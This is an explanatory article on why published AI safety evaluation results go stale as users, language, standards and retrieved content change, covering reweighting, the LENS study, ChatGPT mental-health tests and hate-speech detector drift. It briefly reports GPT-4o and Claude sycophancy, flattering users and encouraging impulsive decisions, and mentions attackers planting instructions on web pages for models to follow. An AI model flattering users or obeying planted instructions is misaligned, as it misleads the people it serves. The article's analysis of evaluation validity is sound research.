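# How Safety Evaluation Results Lose Validity as the World Around a Model Changes

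## How can a safety result lose validity when the model has not changed?

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something harmful, such as explaining how to build a weapon or encouraging a user who talks of self-harm. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a document called a system card. The model may then stay in use unchanged for months. Meanwhile, its users and their questions change, words take on new meanings, facts go out of date, and attackers think up new tricks. The published result can end up describing conditions that no longer exist, even though the model is the same.

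### What an evaluation measures and what people conclude from it

Most safety evaluations consist of a set of prompts (requests or tasks sent to the model) and a rule for scoring the answers. The result is a failure rate, the share of answers that break the rule. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, the standardised and usually public form of such tests, and similarly defined a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric. For an evaluation in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI modelled the prompts on difficult conversations from real use, including cases that its earlier models had handled badly. The scoring rule checks whether the model's response and actions break OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI reports the share that pass, and the remainder is the failure rate.

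That rate depends on more than the model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) writes that it also depends on how testers try to draw out harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of these changes the rate without changing the model. The unit of counting matters too. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) had led Claude 2, an early model, to give a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But its testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, and Kaur points out that the rate per response can't be calculated from the published count.

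Kaur says that developers present such figures as evidence that a model is safe enough to deploy. They are using the model's behaviour on the test to infer how it will behave under conditions that the test did not include. OpenAI warns that its error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". But according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), organisations that deploy an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) naturally assume that a high score means it is ready for real work.

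People also tend to state the inference without a date. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative mainly about models that keep learning in use, states the common view of models that do not: "The evaluation remains valid until the next discrete update". That is right about the model, but it leaves out everything else that determines how often the model fails.

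A test result has external validity if it represents behaviour outside the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes its definition from the literature on experiments, where external validity means that a causal finding holds across variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, add that a result must also hold across time periods and workflows. Time is harder to test, because a tester can recruit different people or try a different setting but cannot sample next year's prompts. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international group of experts describe an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and real-world performance. One reason they give is that early testing cannot anticipate all future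 failures.

### The frozen model and the system around it

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. A frozen model has weights that no longer change after release. Nearly all of today's models are frozen, including those that seem to remember their users. The Oxford essay explains that when a chatbot recalls a name or reads an uploaded file, it looks the information up and its weights stay the same.

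Users usually interact with the frozen model as part of a deployed system that also includes a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), filters, tools, search and routing, which decides where each request goes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted organisations. When Anthropic tested the model on its own website, the safety instructions in the system prompt there improved its handling of harmful requests.

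A score can describe the model alone or the whole system, and readers have to check which. OpenAI runs its main tests without the system's safeguards to see how the model behaves alone. Anthropic states which of the two products it used for each test, and unless it notes otherwise, the results come from the final snapshot, a fixed version of the model. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recommended testing the model both with and without the rest of the system.

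Some critics doubt that safety belongs to the model at all. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay on AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a phishing email. The text may say only that a deadline is near and that the reader should open a link. The email is malicious because of the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual material involving children, which is harmful however it is used. A reply titled *ai safety is sometimes a model property* objects that some protections work best inside the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The dispute is mostly about where to put defences. Neither side denies that part of what makes an answer harmful lies outside the weights and can change while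 they stay fixed, which is enough for a test result to lose validity.

### The failure rate at a given time

A formula makes it easier to see what can change. The failure rate at time t is

R_t = E[ h_t( x, f(x, e_t) ) ], with x coming from P_t.

Here x is a prompt, and P_t is the prompt distribution, meaning how often each kind of request occurs at time t. The frozen model is f. For a whole deployed system, f stands for the model plus its system prompt, filters and routing, all held fixed. e_t is whatever the model's tools and searches return at time t, and f(x, e_t) is the model's answer given those returns. The function h_t takes the prompt and the answer and equals 1 if the answer is a failure by the standards of time t, and 0 if it is acceptable. E is the average over all prompts, weighted by how often each kind occurs, so R_t is the share of requests at time t that end in failure.

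A test on release day estimates R_0. Someone who reads the system card six months later wants the rate for that month, which can differ from R_0 because P, h and e can change over time even though f stays the same.

The first possibility is that P, the mix of inputs, changes while the right judgement of each input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, covariates being their word for a model's inputs. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a spam filter that catches all the spam sent so far, until spammers write messages unlike any before. The new messages are still spam by the old definition. Li and colleagues interviewed developers, one of whom had noticed a wave of bad advice about the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, a subject that an older test might hardly cover. Shevlane and colleagues had already argued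 in 2023 that testing must continue after release because users find new applications and new ways of prompting. For similar reasons, Anthropic updated its tests of longer conversations for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with "evolving threat vectors and adversarial behaviors".

Releasing a model can itself cause the shift. In the textbook's hypothetical example, a lender's model links Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants start wearing Oxfords but are no more creditworthy than before. People who want harmful help from a chatbot likewise learn which requests it refuses and rephrase them.

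Concept shift is a change in h, meaning that the right judgement of the same input changes. The textbook's examples are diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles and what counts as fashionable. In safety testing, a word that was harmless when the testers wrote their prompts may since have become a slur, so an answer that repeats it would have passed then but should fail now. Another developer interviewed suggested that the models contribute to this, since people expect different things of a model once their community has lived with it for a while. Developers also revise their own rules. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should not generally compare scores from earlier system cards with the latest ones. Test scores reflect the company's rules, which can change faster or slower than the judgement of users and society.

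The remaining term, e, matters for models that search the web or use other tools. The same prompt to the same weights can produce a different answer because a web page has changed, whether through new facts or because an attacker has planted instructions on it for the model to follow. Keeping e as a separate term is more useful than counting the retrieved page as part of the input and calling this covariate shift too, because a tester who looks only at the prompts would not notice the change.

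In practice, the three often change together. For their interviews, Li and colleagues prepared a scenario in which a false claim, that taking acetaminophen in pregnancy causes autism in children, suddenly spreads online. Many users start asking chatbots about it, which changes P, and the benchmark has no item on the subject. If the model searches the web, it will now also find pages that repeat the claim, which changes e.

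### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives three kinds of prompt and that its failure rate for each kind stays constant.

| Kind of prompt | Failure rate | Share on release day | Share some months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 97.9% | 89% |
| Emotional support | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| New attack | 20% | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Failure rate over all prompts** | | **0.158%** | **0.489%** |

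The totals are weighted averages. On release day, failures on the three kinds of prompt make up 0.098%, 0.04% and 0.02% of all prompts, for a total of 0.158%. Some months later they make up 0.089%, 0.2% and 0.2%, for a total of 0.489%, about three times as much. The failure rate for each kind of prompt in the table still holds, and only the total is out of date. Ordinary prompts accounted for 62% of failures at first but only 18% later, so a team still working through the original list would mostly be fixing a kind of failure that is now in the minority.

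This kind of error is fairly easy to correct. Dive into Deep Learning gives the standard method, which is to weight each test item by how common it is now divided by how common it was in the test. Here an ordinary prompt counts 0.91 times, an emotional-support prompt 5 times and an attack prompt 10 times, and the old results then give 0.489%. If the developer kept the results by class, this takes only a sample of recent prompts, and nobody has to run the model again or judge new answers.

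The method fails where the test has no items to weight. If attackers found their trick only after release, its share on release day was zero, and no multiplier can correct for that. In the general case, Kaur supposes that all the harm lies in prompts that the test almost never samples and that users send nearly all the time. The test will then find no failures, even though the failure rate in use can be close to 100%. A clean result therefore puts no upper limit on failures in use unless someone can defend an assumption that links the test prompts to the prompts users send. The classes are also coarser than the table suggests, so the 2% may stop being true if more of the people who seek emotional support are in acute crisis.

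Reweighting can't correct for a change in h or e. Suppose standards for emotional support tighten, so that 4% of emotional support answers count as failures instead of 2%. With the release-day mix, the total failure rate rises from 0.158% to 0.198%, but the tester has to regrade the stored answers by the new standard to find this out. If search results have changed, the stored answers are out of date, and the tester has to run the prompts again.

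Many published rates measure how often a model fails on one class of question but don't give that class's share of all use. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study in which physicians assessed 888 answers from four public chatbots to medical questions and judged between 5% and 13% of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot. They note that the study does not estimate how often unsafe advice occurs in routine use. Such an estimate would require knowing how common these questions are, and it would hold only for the period in which the questions were counted.

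### A changed model, and a test that was weak from the start

Two other problems can look the same from outside. One is that f itself has changed. Developers retrain models, and the Oxford essay describes a hypothetical future coding assistant whose weights shift each time a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. Users who push back on a refusal often have legitimate reasons, so the assistant might gradually learn to refuse less. The old result would then describe a different model, even if the mix of prompts had stayed the same. Shevlane and colleagues list model updates separately from unexpected behaviour in use as reasons to test after release. Outsiders cannot always tell whether the model or the mix of prompts has changed, since developers sometimes alter a deployed system without announcing it.

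The other is that the test never supported the claim, perhaps because it was too small. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model that fails on 0.1% of such prompts would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520, and that a run with no failures rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 0.57%. Both totals in the worked example are below 0.57%, so a run of that size with no failures on release day would have been compatible with either.

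The prompts may also have differed from real use from the start. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, as Kaur acknowledges, so a benchmark of attacks might still resemble real attacks. But this kind of mismatch exists before anything in the world changes. Contamination, in which a test's items reach the model through training or search, can also invalidate a score without any change in what users ask.

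A larger sample makes the estimated failure rate more precise, but the estimate still goes out of date. A test of 100,000 prompts from the release-day mix would put the failure rate at 0.158%, give or take about 0.025 percentage points, yet some months later the same model would be failing three times as often.

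## What changes when different people use the model for different things?

In the worked example, emotional-support prompts rose from 2% to 10% of use within months. Those numbers were invented, but developers' figures show that the mix of users and uses can shift by similar amounts.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% by mid-2025. The mix of users also changed. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the share of users with typically feminine names, among those whose names could be classified, rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

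OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English. Separate safety scores for each language, such as those in the benchmark AIR-BENCH Live, therefore matter more than they once did. The report also found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task, so the mix of prompts would change even if nobody new joined.

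A developer can also change what people use a model for by adding a feature. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. The mix of users can change too. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 or over rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

Claude's users also changed. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that personal use had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations on its website since the previous report, while coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the report attributed this to more casual users signing up and many students being on winter break. Coursework fell by 12 points in countries on holiday and by 5 points in countries where schools were open. Part of the change would therefore reverse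 when term began, and a developer who retested on a sample from the holidays would have too little coursework in the test.

The figures from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) cover only accounts that individuals manage, and exclude business accounts and the coding agent Codex. Some outside evidence supports the general direction, though. A study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that writing and technical help dominated early use outside work, and that practical guidance and information seeking rose later.

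The mix of uses mattered in the worked example because the model failed more often at some uses than at others, and the same is true of Claude. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 to study how people ask for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). If new relationship conversations made up a tenth of the total and the old mix made up the rest, the overall rate would rise from 9% to 10.6% without any change to the model.

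### The LENS study

The largest attempt to measure both the shift in prompts and its effect on models is LENS (LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt distribution Shift). In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took their data from WildChat, a collection of a million queries made between April 2023 and May 2024 by people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. They kept the roughly 479,000 opening prompts that a classifier had labelled as English, along with the models' replies.

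They then built 192 pairings of training data with prompts from a different setting:

- **Time (64 pairings).** They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal-sized groups, which they call months, and tested models on prompts from a later month than any in the training data.
- **User group (56 pairings).** They treated each internet address as one user and grouped users by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day.
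- **Place (72 pairings).** They used nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

For each pairing, they fine-tuned a small open model on the training data to imitate the replies of OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned a second copy, the "oracle", on data from the new setting. In one time pairing, for example, the first model learned from months 0 to 2 and the oracle from months 0 to 5, and both then answered prompts from month 5 that neither had seen. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which answer was better or declared a tie. They fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each of 27 datasets, which produced 81 models besides the oracles. With 100 prompts per pairing, there were 57,600 comparisons.

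To measure how far the prompts had shifted, Seegmiller and Preum used MAUVE, a score that other researchers had designed in 2021 for comparing machine-written text with human text. Call the training prompts P and the new prompts Q. The calculation starts with 1,000 prompts from each. The language model turns every prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar prompts close together. A clustering step sorts the vectors into groups, so that P and Q each become a list of shares, one per group. The next step blends the two lists:

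R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ running from 0 to 1.

For each blend R_λ, the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much information is lost when R_λ stands in for P and when it stands in for Q. It then converts each loss to a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means no loss. Plotting the two values against each other as λ varies gives a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. Identical sets score 1 because no information is lost at any λ, while sets with no group in common score close to 0.

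| Difference between the prompts | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 0.96 | | | |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The prompts clearly shifted. The similarity between training and test prompts, as measured by MAUVE, fell as the time between them grew, and prompts from different places barely overlapped. MAUVE doesn't show what changed, so Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 contrasting pairs of prompts. They found that later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format, while heavy users often reused the same template.

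### What the 73% figure means

The abstract of the LENS paper reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the first model lost, averaged over time, user group and place. It does not mean that performance fell by 73%. A slightly less detailed answer counts as a loss just as a useless one does, so the figure does not measure how much worse the answers were.

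For time, which matters most to someone reading an old system card, the earlier model lost about 54% of comparisons, excluding ties. Two equally good models would each lose 50%. The losses grew with the lag, so the effect is probably real, but it is far smaller than the headline result.

LENS compares a frozen model with an oracle trained on more recent data, so it also doesn't measure whether the frozen model gets worse. That would require scoring the same model on prompts from its own period and on later ones. The frozen model might answer new prompts as well as old ones and still score lower than the oracle, because the oracle learned from more relevant examples.

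MAUVE can't explain the much heavier losses across user groups and places either. By this measure, user groups differed less than time periods did, yet losses were twice as common. Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for time periods, but the loss rate was 77% instead of 44%. One likely reason is that the training sets for time periods overlap (months 0 to 5 include months 0 to 2), while those for user groups and places don't. The differences between places may also reflect something other than geography. One of the published examples from Paris is in French, despite the English filter, and both examples from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports, which suggests that a few prolific users may have a large effect on the results.

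WildChat's users aren't typical of chatbot users. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that 41% of Australian WildChat conversations unrelated to work were self-expression, compared with 11% in OpenAI's global figures. Some of that gap could come from comparing Australians with users worldwide.

Most importantly, LENS did not measure safety. Seegmiller and Preum started from a version of WildChat without toxic conversations, and they asked the judge to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. A model that answered a dangerous request in full could beat one that refused. The study is good evidence that prompts change within a year, but weak evidence of how that change affects safety results.

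In *StabilityBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a simulated conversation in front of each item in existing tests, varying the user's first language, education, insurance status and manner of speaking but leaving the final question unchanged. On StrongReject, which tests whether models resist harmful requests, models failed between 2.5% and 12.5% of the items they had previously handled correctly. These rates leave out items that went from failure to success, so they overstate the net change. When a second model checked whether the altered items still posed the same task, only 35% of the StrongReject items passed, compared with at least 93% for the other three tests. Kondrup and colleagues think this is partly because the checking model refused to deal with harmful text. They also can't say whether the user's background or the longer conversation caused the failures. The result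 is a reason to test with varied users, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

The clearest documented case of a use that received little testing is emotional support. It first became prominent in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the new version began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that results from tests before release had generally looked good, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Meanwhile, people had started to ask ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", a use that OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

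Both the model and its use had changed in this episode, so it can't separate their effects, but a later case can. On August 15, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. It also admitted that safeguards could weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give a harmful answer many messages later.

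OpenAI went on to write two new tests, one for emotional reliance on the chatbot and one for delusions, psychosis and mania. It ran them on the unchanged August snapshot and on an updated version from October 3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of responses that passed:

| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent (existing test) | 87.4% | 93.3% |
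| Self-harm instructions (existing test) | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI tested the same snapshot that it had released, so the weakness behind the low scores in the August column was already present on release day. Use (P in the formula) had changed over the preceding year or so, and the tests did not yet reflect that change. The scores don't show that use changed after August 15, since OpenAI had already described the growth in personal advice in May. The standard for judging responses (h) did change after release, as OpenAI worked with clinicians to define good and bad responses in detail and made its rules on delusions and emotional dependence more explicit.

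OpenAI again chose cases that its models handled badly, so a pass rate of 27% doesn't mean that the model failed most distressed users. The improvement was also smaller in real use than on the tests. Failures on the mental health test fell by 90% between the two versions, while OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates a 65% fall in real conversations of this kind. For emotional reliance, the figures are 95% and about 80%. The clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

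Such conversations are a tiny share of use, which helps explain how a test can miss them. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one. But 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about a million people based on the 700 million weekly users OpenAI reported in 2025. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

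Use by minors raises a further problem because the right answer can depend on the user's age. Advice on extreme dieting might be acceptable for an adult athlete but dangerous for a 13-year-old who types the same words, so a test has to treat age as part of the input. OpenAI said that it had once specified a single ideal behaviour for all users, and added protections for under-18s as ChatGPT grew. Outsiders can't easily track how use by minors changes, because the user figures that OpenAI published in June 2026 exclude people under 18.

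The input may also have to include earlier conversations, because a request can look harmless until someone reads it alongside what the same person wrote last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry such context from one conversation to the next. With the notes, GPT-5.5 Instant gave 39% more safe responses in tests on suicide and self-harm, and 52% more in tests on harm to others. OpenAI published only these relative gains, so readers can't tell how often the model still failed.

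## What happens to hate speech tests as language changes?

A hate speech test consists of posts that people have labelled hateful or harmless, and the score reflects how well a model's labels match theirs. The model may be a detector that platforms use for moderation or a general chatbot that a tester asks to sort the posts. Changes in language can make the score misleading, either because the model doesn't understand a new insult or because the label on an old post is no longer right.

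### New words and changed meanings

When an insult appears after a detector's training has ended, the detector has only the rest of the post as evidence of what the insult means. A test written before the insult existed can't reveal this problem because it doesn't include the insult. Old words can also become insults. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult.

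Other words were already rude and became more offensive, as certain terms for Asian communities did during the Covid-19 pandemic. A post using one of these terms that annotators labeled as not hateful in 2019 might deserve a different label in 2021. This change in the correct label is called concept shift. A test that keeps the old labels can score an outdated detector above an up-to-date one, because it marks the up-to-date detector's correct answer as an error.

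Words that become insults often keep their harmless meanings. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) presents a historical lexicon of 19 such English words, including "snowflake", "karen" and "curry". The researchers started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive words. They kept words that had both a neutral and an offensive definition and that appeared in both American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. One language model then judged the definitions without seeing the word. To find words whose status had changed, two versions of Google's Gemini 3 judged the remaining words twice, once in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and once as a modern one. The researchers made the final selection by hand.

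Repeated runs of the same Gemini model agreed on only about 20% of the words, so the 19 words are better seen as examples than as a complete list. All 19 moved from neutral to derogatory, which Franzese and colleagues attribute to their sources, since newspapers rarely printed slurs. They propose using the lexicon to check whether moderation systems wrongly flag "curry" in a recipe or miss it when it is used as an insult, but they did not test any detector with it.

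Words can also become less hateful, as when a community reclaims a slur as a term of pride or friendship. The right label then depends on who is speaking. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and Perspective API, an older moderation service from Google, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. Over all three slurs, agreement with these labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

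A developer can try to keep up with changes in language by rewriting the rules in a model's prompt. Chance and Chang tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, which helped some models and made others worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved mainly because it became more lenient towards all the posts, including the derogatory ones.

### Why a random split hides the loss

Researchers usually train a detector on part of a labelled dataset and test it on the rest. If they split the posts at random, both parts cover the same months, so the training posts already include the events, names and slang that come up in the test. In use, the detector has to classify posts written after its training data. A chronological split imitates this by training on the older posts and testing on the newest.

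Most of these studies score detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1. A detector has one F1 for hateful posts and another for harmless posts, and macro F1 is their average.

In an early measurement, Florio and colleagues (2020) trained two hate speech detectors on Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on each month from September 2018 to February 2019. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) reports that F1 fell over those six months by 0.23 for one detector and 0.28 for the other.

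Justen and colleagues studied 256,173 comments submitted to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, using the moderators' decisions as labels. They trained one detector only on comments from before the last eight months, and another on an equally large sample from the whole period. They tested both on the same unseen comments from the last eight months. The detector trained only on older comments had an F1 of 0.590, compared with 0.632 for the other. The gap was 0.04 in November 2019 and 0.12 in March 2020, as the pandemic filled the comments with words such as "corona" and "lockdown". Since both detectors judged the same comments, the gap can't be due to the later comments being harder to classify.

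In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) compared random and chronological splits on five datasets in four languages. They kept the share of abusive posts the same in training and test sets so that it could not affect the comparison. The table gives the results for standard language models they trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | Period covered | Macro F1, random split | Macro F1, chronological split |
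|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The loss was largest on the first English dataset. Even a model already trained on other hate speech data caught 84% of the abusive tweets with a random split but 40% with a chronological one. Much of the drop had to do with the Australian cooking show My Kitchen Rules. The people who collected the tweets had searched for the show, and abuse of its contestants was concentrated near the end of the collection period. The contestants' names therefore appeared in the training data under a random split, but most of them appeared only in the test data under a chronological split.

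The Chinese dataset covers eight years but shows almost no loss, possibly because its collectors searched for general terms such as "feminism" instead of current events. How a dataset was collected can therefore matter more than how many years it covers. The English detector mostly lacked knowledge of a new topic, which is a narrower problem than not understanding new language.

Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a chatbot with 30 billion parameters, without training it on either English dataset. It did no worse on the newest tweets than on older ones, and in the first dataset it did better on the newest, perhaps because they contained more swearing. However, the chatbot was newer than all the tweets, so their language was not new to it.

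Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, tested ten models on five social media tasks. They trained each model once on older posts only and once on an equally large set that included posts from the test period. Training only on older posts reduced accuracy most in hate speech detection, by 4.5 percentage points on average, and did not reduce it in sentiment classification.

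But the two hate speech training sets also contained different shares of hateful posts. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados equalised the shares, the average advantage of in-time training fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, and it disappeared for two of the ten models. They also used the same collection of English tweets as Jin and colleagues, including the tweets about a cooking show, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

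### The year-by-year test in Hatevolution

The detectors in these studies had been trained on a particular labelled dataset. Safety testers, however, use models that are already available, so Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 of these, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, smaller open models and the moderation services of OpenAI and Google. The main instruction was to classify a text as "respectful" or "toxic".

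Di Bonaventura and colleagues first tested 20 models on English Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset of online attacks. GPT-4o had the highest average macro F1 across the six years from 2017 to 2022, at 0.71. Between the first and last years, F1 for hateful posts fell for 15 of the 20 models, while F1 for harmless posts rose for 19. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. They suggest that models rely too much on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and so miss newer insults.

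A fall in the share of hateful posts would produce the same pattern. If half of all posts are hateful, a detector that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.80 for both classes. If only 30% are hateful, the same detector's F1 falls to 0.71 for hateful posts and rises to 0.85 for harmless ones. The score for hateful posts falls because false alarms make up more of what the detector flags.

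The published scores suggest that this is what happened. One of the weakest models, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of 0 for hateful posts in every year, apparently because it labelled everything harmless. Such a model's F1 for harmless posts depends only on the share of posts that are harmless, s, and equals 2s / (1 + s). FLAN-T5-small's F1 scores for harmless posts, 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. Given these shares, any other model's two F1 scores are enough to estimate its false negative rate (the share of hateful posts it missed) and its false positive rate (the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged).

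| Model | F1 for hateful posts, 2017 → 2022 | Estimated false negative rate | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-large | 0.50 → 0.38 | 51% → 51% | 44% → 44% |
| Perspective API | 0.49 → 0.44 | 65% → 66% | 8% → 8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 → 0.60 | 19% → 19% | 31% → 36% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 → 0.56 | 26% → 34% | 23% → 30% |

These rough estimates suggest that mT0-large, which Di Bonaventura and colleagues use to illustrate the decline, was no worse in 2022 than in 2017. GPT-4o missed the same share of hateful posts in 2022 but raised somewhat more false alarms. FLAN-T5-xl got worse in both respects. Some models therefore had more trouble with the later posts, but the fall in F1 greatly exaggerates how much.

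The experiment also contained little language that was new to the models. GPT-4o's training data ran until October 2023, after the last of the posts, so the test shows how well it handled posts from different past years, not how a frozen model handles what people write after its training.

Four of the 20 models were versions of the same detector after one, two, three and four rounds of adversarial training, in which people write examples designed to fool a detector and developers then train it on them. Between the first and fourth rounds, macro F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.95 on HateCheck, an older benchmark without dates, but barely changed on the dated Reddit posts, going from 0.60 to 0.59. All four versions judged the same Reddit posts, so a change in the share of hateful posts can't explain how their scores compare, though it might explain the trend over the years.

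### New vocabulary and model rankings

For their second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaces one word of the first with a new term dating from 2020 to 2023. Some terms were new phrases ("long covid"), some combined existing words ("doomscrolling") and some were old words with a new meaning ("ice" for petrol and diesel vehicles). Both sentences in a pair mean the same thing, so a reliable model should give them the same label.

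Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs, with FLAN-T5-large the highest at 16%. GPT-4o changed its label in 9.4%. A low rate isn't always a good sign, since a model that gives every sentence the same label would have a rate of zero. Perspective API had a rate of 2.9% and the highest macro F1, 0.71. The adversarial training didn't help here either. The detector changed its label in 3.5% of pairs after the first round and 6.5% after the fourth.

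Most of the example terms are not insults, so the experiment measures whether unfamiliar words confuse a model more than it measures whether the model recognises new slurs. It also has no comparison with ordinary synonyms, which might also change some labels.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues then examined whether older benchmarks without dates rank the models in the same order as the two experiments. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. For four benchmarks, they report correlations between −0.28 and −0.15 with the year-by-year test, and between −0.31 and 0.19 with the new vocabulary test. They conclude that high scores on static tests do not necessarily carry over to tests that account for time. But with only 20 models, all the 90% confidence intervals include zero.

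More seriously, the correlations don't match the scores in the paper. When the 20 models are ranked by their published scores, each of the four benchmarks has a correlation of between 0.66 and 0.75 with the year-by-year averages. Models that did well on the older benchmarks mostly did well on the dated posts too.

Some detectors still ranked very differently across the tests. The detector with four rounds of adversarial training came first on HateCheck but ninth on the dated posts. GPT-4o, which came first on the dated posts, ranked fifth on HateCheck and eleventh on another benchmark, the Implicit Hate Corpus. Someone who chose by HateCheck score alone would have picked a detector that missed far more of the hateful Reddit posts than GPT-4o did.

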